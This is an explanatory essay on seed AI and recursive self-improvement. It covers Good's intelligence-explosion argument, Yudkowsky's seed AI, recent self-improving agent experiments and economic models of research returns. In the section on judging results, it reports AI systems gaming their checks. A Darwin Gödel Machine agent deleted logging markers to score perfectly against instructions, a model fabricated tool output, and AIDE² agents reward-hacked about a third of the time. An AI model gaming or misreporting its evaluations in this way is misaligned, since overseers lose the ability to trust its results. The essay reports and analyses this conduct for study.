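# Seed AI and recursive self-improvement: could a small, well-funded project reach superintelligence, and what would that mean for safety?

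## What a seed AI is and where the idea came from

A seed AI is an initial artificial intelligence, weaker than the one its makers ultimately want, that they design to improve itself. It finds a way to improve its own design, the improved version looks for the next improvement, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is usually called recursive self-improvement. Its end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Much of the interest in the idea comes from the question of who could carry it out. If the AI does most of the work, a "seed project", an organisation of at most a few hundred people with roughly a billion dollars, might reach superintelligence on its own.

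Writers use "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" loosely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that some people apply the first term to any technology that contributes to its own progress, which would include nearly all technology since the dawn of humanity, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The useful sense is in between, where AI helps build better AI, which is then better at that same work. These economists prefer to study self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds staff or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Most other people use it for a dramatic speed-up of AI progress because AI does the research. Only this weaker sense is worth debating, because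 physics rules out the infinite version.

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years or more, though definitions vary. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only minutes, hours or days as fast, and calls months or years moderate. These speeds would require very rapid growth. Thorstad points out that an intelligence that doubled every two years would still need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world.

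### Good's argument and its missing premise

The underlying argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely. In this version, self-design starts only once the machine has reached the level of a gifted person, and humans pay for all the development up to that point.

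The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It is short enough to set out in full:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. If people designed it, that includes machines better than itself.
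4. Its successor is in the same position, and so is the successor's successor. The result, which Good thought beyond question, is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step is the weak one. The definition guarantees that the first machine can outdo its human designers, but it doesn't specify how much better the second or third machine will be. An explosion requires each gain to be large enough to keep the series going.

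Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the gap in Good's argument explicit. In his notation, AI₁ is the first machine smarter than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Good's conclusion follows by mathematical induction if every machine AIₙ can produce an AIₙ₊₁ that is smarter by at least δ. This requires assuming that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Good, called this assumption the proportionality thesis and considered it the most promising point for an opponent to attack.

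How far the machines improve depends on the size of the gain at each generation. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the machines pass a hundred times the starting level after 49 generations, a multiple that Chalmers offers as an example of what might count as superintelligence. He also describes a case in which the gains fade, so that a 10% increase leads to only a 5% increase at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is still better than its maker, so Good's third step holds each time, but the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting level.

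The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. Thorstad argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that the philosophical defences do not supply it. That seems right, but there is no more reason to assume that the improvements fade than that they don't. Whether they fade in AI research is an empirical question, and nobody had any data on it in 1965.

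Chalmers remarked that the chain need not begin at the human level, which leads directly to the idea of seed AI. A much less intelligent system could start it if that system could improve itself or design a better successor. He added that it was not obvious that any such system exists.

### Yudkowsky's seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could be built. He was a self-taught American theorist, about nineteen years old, who posted regularly on the Extropians mailing list, where technological optimists discussed life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. By late 1998 he was telling the list that a seed AI would be a "quick kill", a direct route to greater-than-human intelligence. His low estimate of the cost was about a billion dollars. When another member asked how he had reached that figure, Yudkowsky said it was purely intuitive, a guess based on the number of programmers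 and the time they would need.

A year later, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own invention in a message headed *Re: AI*. He defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. In his description, it redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses its new intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to build new infrastructure through nanotechnology.

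Yudkowsky worked out the design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and then in a long theoretical chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). The chapter describes four stages in a seed AI's understanding of code. In the first, the AI can make a program faster without changing its method, as optimising compilers (tools that translate source code into efficient machine instructions) already did. In the second, it understands enough of what the code is for to change the method. Yudkowsky judged this out of reach in 2002, but coding models now do it routinely. In the third, it can connect a measure of useful thinking to the algorithm responsible, so it can invent and test replacements. In the fourth, it has a concept of intelligence as a whole and can add a new mental process that fits in with the rest.

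In the same chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is weakly self-improving because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains doing the work stay the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that one therefore cannot infer the speed of strong self-improvement from the history of weak self-improvement. He also restated Good's missing premise as a "ladder question": does climbing one rung reveal enough further improvements to reach the next? He said nobody knew at which rung the climb would become self-sustaining.

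Yudkowsky wanted people to write the seed by hand. He believed that intelligence depends on many specialised parts working together, as a body depends on its organs, and he blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would produce everything else. He thought neural networks and simulated evolution relied on this kind of simplicity. They could learn narrow tasks but provided no design for the whole mind, and he saw little sense in leaving that design to blind trial and error when intelligent designers were available. A designed program also suited self-improvement, because its parts would have functions that the program itself could come to understand and revise. In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), his first goals were to get the parts working in isolation, and then working together on a single "choreographed" thought whose every step the team had arranged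 in advance.

At first, Yudkowsky did not expect a small non-profit to do this alone. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He wanted open-source volunteers and a whole commercial industry to do most of the work, with a non-profit institute at the centre. The institute would hire one or two full-time developers, later a couple of dozen people, and be funded by foundation grants and gifts from Silicon Valley millionaires. His target date was 2010, and preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first and destroy humanity. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. He later added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete, because a better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with fewer resources.

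Yudkowsky had several reasons for this confidence. He thought the scarce input was good design, which a few brilliant people could supply. Computing power was getting cheaper each year, and a project could rent a supercomputer for the final run. He also thought an AI with a built-in sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched them at anything else. Humans have no such sense, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter.

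The seed itself would still be hard to build. Yudkowsky guessed in February 2002 that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into making the AI "Friendly", his word for reliably beneficial to humans. He wrote in the 2002 chapter that self-improvement follows from having a seed AI and is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Early on, the program would be too weak to help much, and the human programmers would do nearly everything. Yudkowsky therefore expected the small team to solve most of the problem of AI before the machine did a serious share of the work. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, never built a seed AI.

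### From written code to trained models

Today's developers train a neural network rather than writing out the parts of a mind. A neural network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Developers then train the model on tasks. It attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. All this training takes weeks or months on clusters of specialised chips. If the developers publish the trained model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, it is called an open-weight model.

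Researchers do not know in advance which changes to this recipe will help, so they test ideas in smaller training runs first. They therefore need chips for testing ideas (experimental compute), as well as for training the final model (training compute) and running trained models (inference compute). Better ideas raise algorithmic efficiency, which means it takes less computation to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, by 2026, better algorithms alone had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

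Trained models now take part in this research. A model connected to tools that let it read files and write and run programs is called an agent, and it can pursue a task through many steps. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* discusses Good's idea alongside two such agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can write code for an hour or more without human involvement. This closes the loop that Good imagined. Researchers and AI agents together improve the algorithms, better algorithms produce a more capable model, and that model is a better research agent. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the loop alone is not enough to produce Good's intelligence explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find, or another input, such as human judgement, data or chips, may limit progress.

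The meaning of "seed" has shifted accordingly. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, still defines a seed AI as a system that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. A present-day seed would be a trained model plus the software around it: its instructions, tools, memory and the programs that check its work. Most of its ability is in the model's parameters, which no one can read and edit as a programmer edits a line of code. It can therefore improve in two ways. It can rewrite the surrounding software, in changes that cost little and are quick to test, but this leaves the model the same and comes close to what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement. Or it can improve the training recipe and produce a new model, which changes the improver itself but requires experiments and another training run. Yudkowsky's seed could, on paper, keep improving on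 the computer it already had, while a trained seed needs someone to pay for more computing each time it produces a new model.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that a small, well-funded project could reach superintelligence can now be divided into four steps, all of which have to hold. If only the third failed, for instance, self-improving AI might still be built, but by the companies and governments that own the largest computing clusters.

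1. **A modest first system suffices.** The project can build or obtain a seed well short of superintelligence that already does useful work on its own design. Yudkowsky had only a few precedents to point to, chiefly Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules. A project today could begin with an open-weight model that someone else paid to train.
2. **Its gains compound.** Each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to keep the process going. This is Good's missing premise, the difference between the series that reaches a hundredfold and the one that stalls at 21%.
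3. **Money and chips do not stop it.** Either the route needs little computation, or early success pays for more. Yudkowsky expected that a project with an important result might attract new funding and give its AI hundreds of times as much computing power.
4. **Rivals do not keep up.** Larger organisations have more staff and chips and can run the same loop, so the small project needs a lead that they cannot close by copying its ideas or finding them independently. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this step with Yudkowsky at length in 2008.

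## How a program can improve itself

The first step of the claim requires a system that can already do useful work on its own design. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1980s, and the recent ones do improve. But most of them get better at some task without getting better at finding improvements, and Good's intelligence explosion requires both.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a precise version of this distinction. They use "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes, and write one round of improvement as

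X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here X is what changes, k is its version number, Φ is the feedback on how well X performs, and I is the improver. X could be a piece of code, a model's parameters, or the software around the model, called the harness. In ordinary engineering, X changes and I stays the same. Self-improvement becomes recursive only when I changes too and later rounds use the revised I.

### Loops that improve something else

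The simplest loops cannot change themselves. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published one in 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as repeatedly editing a single piece of work and keeping each edit that improves a score on held-back data. The scoring method, the rule for keeping edits and the agent that makes them all stay fixed while the code improves.

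AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, does the same with a population of programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that automatically scores any version of it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the evaluator stays fixed while AlphaEvolve works on algorithms and hardware designs. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. Since Gemini also proposes the changes in AlphaEvolve, the system helped to train its own successor. This loop is real but weak, because a 1% saving makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train but no better at finding the next saving.

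### Programs that edit themselves

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko could change its own rules. Lenat's earlier program, AM, looked for interesting mathematical concepts by following a fixed set of heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. In Eurisko, the heuristics were entries that other heuristics could inspect, rate and rewrite, so a rule for finding good rules could work on itself. Lenat supplied the first concepts and heuristics, and the program kept a numerical rating of each. He also reviewed the results and threw out bad ones. The interpreter that ran the heuristics stayed as he had written it.

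Hall (2007), an American computer scientist, says in *Self-improving AI* that AM and Eurisko both seemed to work well at first and then stalled. Critics have cited them ever since as examples of the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine can improve itself without limit. Hall finds this ironic, because the two programs came closer than anything else to the kind of learning their critics said was missing. He thinks such programs stall because each new concept or rule can combine with all the old ones, which leaves more and more to search. Unless the program also gets better at choosing where to look, it finds less and less.

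Language models help with this, because they have read a great deal of code and tend to propose changes that a programmer might actually make. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used this to build a coding agent that rewrites itself. The first version was deliberately basic. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The model's parameters never changed, but the agent could rewrite its own tools, instructions and way of working. The system made 80 new agents with this loop:

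1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and has n working children gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight.
2. Show the parent's logs from a failed task to a second model, OpenAI's o1, which proposes one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change to its own code. The result is a child.
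4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On the harder benchmark, the top performers face another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The first factor in the weight favours agents that score well, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children gets about the same weight as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Weak agents can therefore still be selected. This is useful because a change that lowers the score at first can make a later improvement possible. The best agent's line of descent includes two such drops in score.

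On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Through sensible engineering changes, the agent learned to edit a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best one.

Some of the improvement carried over to other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the one evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the harness evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini added only about one percentage point when the team moved it to either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot result looks to me more like evidence against it.

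The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the best scores on the subsets of tasks that the loop used, where the first agent had scored 20% and 14%:

| Version of the method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

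The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. When the original agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11. So self-improvement helped, but most of the gain came from ordinary search with a fixed improver. The archive mattered more than self-improvement, since there was almost no progress without it.

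A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. A project with a billion dollars could easily afford this, but these costs cover only improving the harness around a model that Anthropic had already paid to train.

AIDE², from the start-up Weco AI, applies the idea to AI research. An inner agent tries to improve code on machine-learning and programming tasks, within a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on private data that the inner agent never sees. In one eight-day run, Srikanth and colleagues tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's engineers had spent two years on an agent that scored 0.749. Two more runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.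 The best evolved agent also matched or beat the human-made one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests.

AIDE² replaced two years of engineering with eight days of search, which is impressive. But in the main run, it improved a research agent without changing the human-made agent that did all the rewriting.

### Has anyone improved the improver?

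One can test whether an improver has got better by giving the old and new versions the same starting system and budget, then comparing the gains they produce. Liu and colleagues recommend such comparisons because a high-scoring agent may not be a good improver. They cite the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin version, whose results show that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the machine therefore guides its search with a measure of the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants.

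*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a handwritten procedure, which the agent cannot edit, to turn test results into proposed changes. This works because editing oneself is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not have the same effect. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes in one program, and can edit both. The model, the choice of parents and the scoring stay fixed.

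To measure the improver, the team froze it, had it produce up to 50 new agents for a task, and recorded how much the best one outscored the starting agent. They first evolved hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. They then transferred the hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original improver achieved a median gain of 0.0 and the evolved improver 0.63. Transferring only the improver gave 0.62, while transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.10. The evolved improver had acquired general methods, such as keeping a record of scores across versions and notes on what had worked.

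However, the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. The advantage also faded in a longer test. After 200 rounds in which the hyperagents could keep changing themselves, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

MetaRSI-v1 can change more of itself. It generates training data, edits the harness and retrains the model's parameters. A scheduler decides which of these to do next, and another layer revises the scheduler after each round. Tan and colleagues used the same model in every role, so no stronger model could act as a teacher. Liu and colleagues report that in the second round the revised improver gained 7.2 points, against 4.9 for an unrevised one with the same budget. Over five rounds, the revised improver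 gained 26.2 points and the unrevised one 20.7. The budget did not include the resources used to revise the improver. The gain per round shrank in both cases, so progress slowed even when the improver was getting better, much as in Chalmers's example of fading gains.

For their "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues took the best agent from the first 50 steps of AIDE², made it the outer agent, and compared it with the human-made one that had produced it. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The evolved agent was at best about as good an improver as the human-made one, finishing at an average of 0.780 against 0.782. It seemed to get there in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to be sure, and more runs would have cost too much.

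These experiments show that a program can get better at making improvements. The comparisons range from five rounds for MetaRSI-v1 to 200 for the hyperagents, and none shows gains that grow from one round to the next.

### The Gödel machine and the limits of theory

In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It exists only on paper. The machine starts with a goal and a formal description of itself and its surroundings. It searches for a proof that some rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone, and makes the change only when it finds one, so it needs no benchmark or human judge.

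Such proofs are rarely available. A machine might well prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as a slow one, but nobody can prove that a new tool for running tests will improve a coding agent. Zhang and colleagues point out in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that such a tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how its model was trained and what else it is doing. They therefore replaced the proof with an experiment.

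*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys deeper obstacles. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program has an interesting property, such as being very intelligent. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, which makes it hard for a machine to certify a successor that reasons as it does. These results limit a machine that requires proof before it changes itself much more than one that tries changes and keeps those that work.

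Other limits in the survey apply more widely, but they are weaker than they sound:

- Physics limits how much any computer can do. Yampolskiy concedes that we are obviously far from running out of matter for building supercomputers.
- Some problems leave no room for improvement. A program that plays checkers perfectly cannot play it better. AI research is hardly in that position.
- Matthew Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of a self-improving program, roughly the length of its shortest description, grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The reason is simple: one can describe version n as "run the first program for n rounds", and writing down n takes few digits. But this assumes a closed system, while a real one learns from data and experiments. A short program can also be a very capable one.
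- Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that a program can never make itself able to solve a problem it could not solve before, because the rewriting would count as part of its solution. This mostly redefines "able". A program that needs a year of rewriting before it can solve a problem in a second has still improved.

His more practical worry is that bugs causing no visible harm are hard to detect, so they can accumulate over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors.

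Hall asked whether there is a level of ability beyond which a system can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program. One argument against it is that chimpanzees learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and humans do not improve their own minds exponentially either. Another argument, from learning theory, is that a system that learns quickly must make strong assumptions about what it will find, and these assumptions limit what it can learn.

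On the other side, Hall argues that whatever made AM stall should also have stopped evolution at single-celled life, but it did not. His best argument is that individual scientists get old and set in their ways, but the scientific community has no obvious ceiling and keeps overturning its own assumptions. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. He concludes that universality is possible, though an average individual might fall just short of it.

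This seems right, but it helps a small project less than it appears to. Science improves without an obvious limit, but it takes centuries and a great many people and experiments. Hall inferred that a takeoff would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and would therefore be slower than others feared. He also expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That was a poor prediction, since programming was one of the first things that language models did well.

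*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a newer paper, argues that today's models lack an ability essential to self-improvement, which is to simulate their own operation and use the result to choose changes. It proposes that this ability marks a threshold similar to one John von Neumann described for machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that below some critical complexity a machine can only make simpler machines, while above it a machine can make ones more complex than itself. His self-reproducing machine needed both a working body and a description of that body. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs with access to their own description can exist. But a language model cannot read its own parameters in this sense, and the researchers found no evidence that any current model has the full ability.

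They connect this to the finding that models that criticise and revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and often make their answers worse without outside feedback. They call introspection only a candidate condition, and say that their verdict on current models does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

An AI probably does not need to understand itself for recursive self-improvement. Human researchers cannot interpret a model's parameters either, but they still improve models by changing the training recipe and testing the result. An AI can do the same if it can tell which result is better.

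### Why judging the results is the weak point

Eurisko already had this problem. One of its heuristics earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. This was the easiest way to raise its score, and Eurisko had no other measure of a heuristic's value.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar in a side experiment. Claude sometimes claimed to have run a tool and made up the output. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this, and detected false reports by checking for markers that the software logged whenever a tool was actually used. One agent genuinely reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone and even though the checking code was hidden from it. Agents cheated this way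 more often when the team did not hide the code. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded the honest one and continued from the one that cheated.

Better judging helps reduce cheating. AIDE² accepts rewrites on the basis of private scores, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether its agents had learned to cheat anyway. They asked the agents to speed up small routines for graphics chips, then put these routines into real training programs to see whether the speed-up survived. The share of cases with reward hacking, where the measured gain did not carry over to the real goal, fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for the human-made agent. Nobody had selected for this drop, so self-improvement does not have to make cheating worse, though the best agent still gamed the measure in about a third of cases.

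Even a fair test can mislead, because scores vary from run to run. A lucky rewrite can look like an improvement, and later rewrites then build on it. Repeating the tests reduces this risk but costs money. In AIDE², testing a rewrite cost far more than proposing it, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a single evaluation on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

This also explains where people have built such loops. In a survey of 45 self-improving systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69% rely on a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also counted 55 working loops across different subjects, 53 of which used an automatic test, a simulation or an attempt to reproduce a known result to evaluate the work. Models can draw on a good deal of information about economics, history and clinical medicine, but these fields have no such loops because no inexpensive test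 can settle whether a piece of work is good. Hyperagents got around this for paper review by using the decisions of real conferences, but a system trained on past human judgements learns to match them rather than surpass them.

Improvements are easier to test in AI research than in history or medicine, since one can measure whether code runs faster or a model makes fewer errors. But a seed AI would need to know whether its successor is more intelligent overall. Yampolskiy notes that changes usually bring losses as well as gains, so one version may be better at chess and the other at poker, and that nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above their own. Testing also takes much more computation when a program changes its underlying model rather than just the harness, since each test then requires a training run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers left such changes out partly for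 that reason.

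## When improvements compound and when they fade

The second step of the claim is that the gains compound. A better AI does better research, but the easy discoveries get used up, so each new one takes more research to find. Improvements compound only if the AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries.

Yudkowsky returned to this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he called it the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which give it more or better thinking to use in the next round. Whether the improvements compound or fade depends on how much each round adds. He wanted both sides of the debate to write down their assumed returns as curves, so that others could check them against history. Some of his evidence came from human evolution. Natural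 selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for millions of years, which suggests that extra intelligence remained useful. This is weak evidence about AI research, because the benefit that mattered in evolution was more surviving offspring, not better designs for brains.

Bostrom put the same idea into a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

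Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies more of this effort than everyone else. Suppose that the effort is then proportional to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Intelligence grows faster than exponentially only if recalcitrance falls.

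This helps organise the argument, but nobody has a unit for either quantity. Economists already had an equation with a similar form whose terms they could estimate.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published this equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

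A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- **λ (lambda) is about crowding.** Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they go only 41% faster, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate.
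- **β (beta) is about depletion**, or "fishing out". If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

Dividing both sides of the Jones equation by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, this rate falls as the technology advances, but progress continues. When β is 0.5, for example, A grows roughly with the square of time. This slowdown is milder than the one in Chalmers's example of fading gains, where the machines never get more than 21% above their starting level. Ord points out that the Jones equation cannot produce such a ceiling, so anyone who expects one has to add it separately.

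Cunningham and colleagues report strong depletion in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. In the equation, the growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the return to research, r. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, one can estimate r without knowing either exponent by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

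### Replacing the researchers

Now suppose that AI can do all of this research as well as people can. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of labour is therefore L = C · A, where C is the computing power available to run them. Putting this into the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without any new staff or chips. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

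Researchers use the letter r for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, while most estimates use it for the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ widely. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. From here on, r means the ratio.

Computing power affects the speed in this equation but not the threshold. A small project with the same algorithms as a large company but a hundredth of the chips would need the same r to accelerate. It would start at a tenth of the company's speed if λ were 0.5, or a hundredth if λ were 1. This is about the strongest theoretical support for a small seed project, but it assumes that chips are needed only to run AI researchers, not their experiments.

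The equation also assumes that efficiency gains translate fully into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition: progress accelerates if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. These are the return to research (r), the percentage rise in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and the percentage rise in capabilities when efficiency rises by 1%. The product quantifies Good's missing premise. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, for instance, r has to be above 2.

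The equation also may not describe intelligence at all. A measures efficiency, so a higher A means more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But the extra labour is useful only if the AIs are already good researchers. A huge number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. The equation therefore assumes AI that already does research as well as people. That is a lower bar than the ultraintelligent machine of Good's 1965 argument, but the equation does not cover how a weaker seed would reach that level.

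### Estimates from the history of AI

The most direct estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote for the research group Epoch AI. They looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They measured output by the growth in each field's algorithmic efficiency, and research effort by the number of papers published in the field. They had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, not yearly figures, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

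The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that the true value has a 90% probability of being in that range, according to the statistical model. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could be below 1 in either field.

Ho and Whitfill also used a second method, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget instead of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing accounted for roughly two thirds of research costs, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency improved about threefold. That gives an r of roughly 0.96. For language models, one method puts r comfortably above the threshold and the other slightly below it.

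These figures also don't show what happens if AI labour multiplies while the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this divides every estimate by three, which takes them all below 1. Nobody knows whether the correction is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results from two versions of their model.

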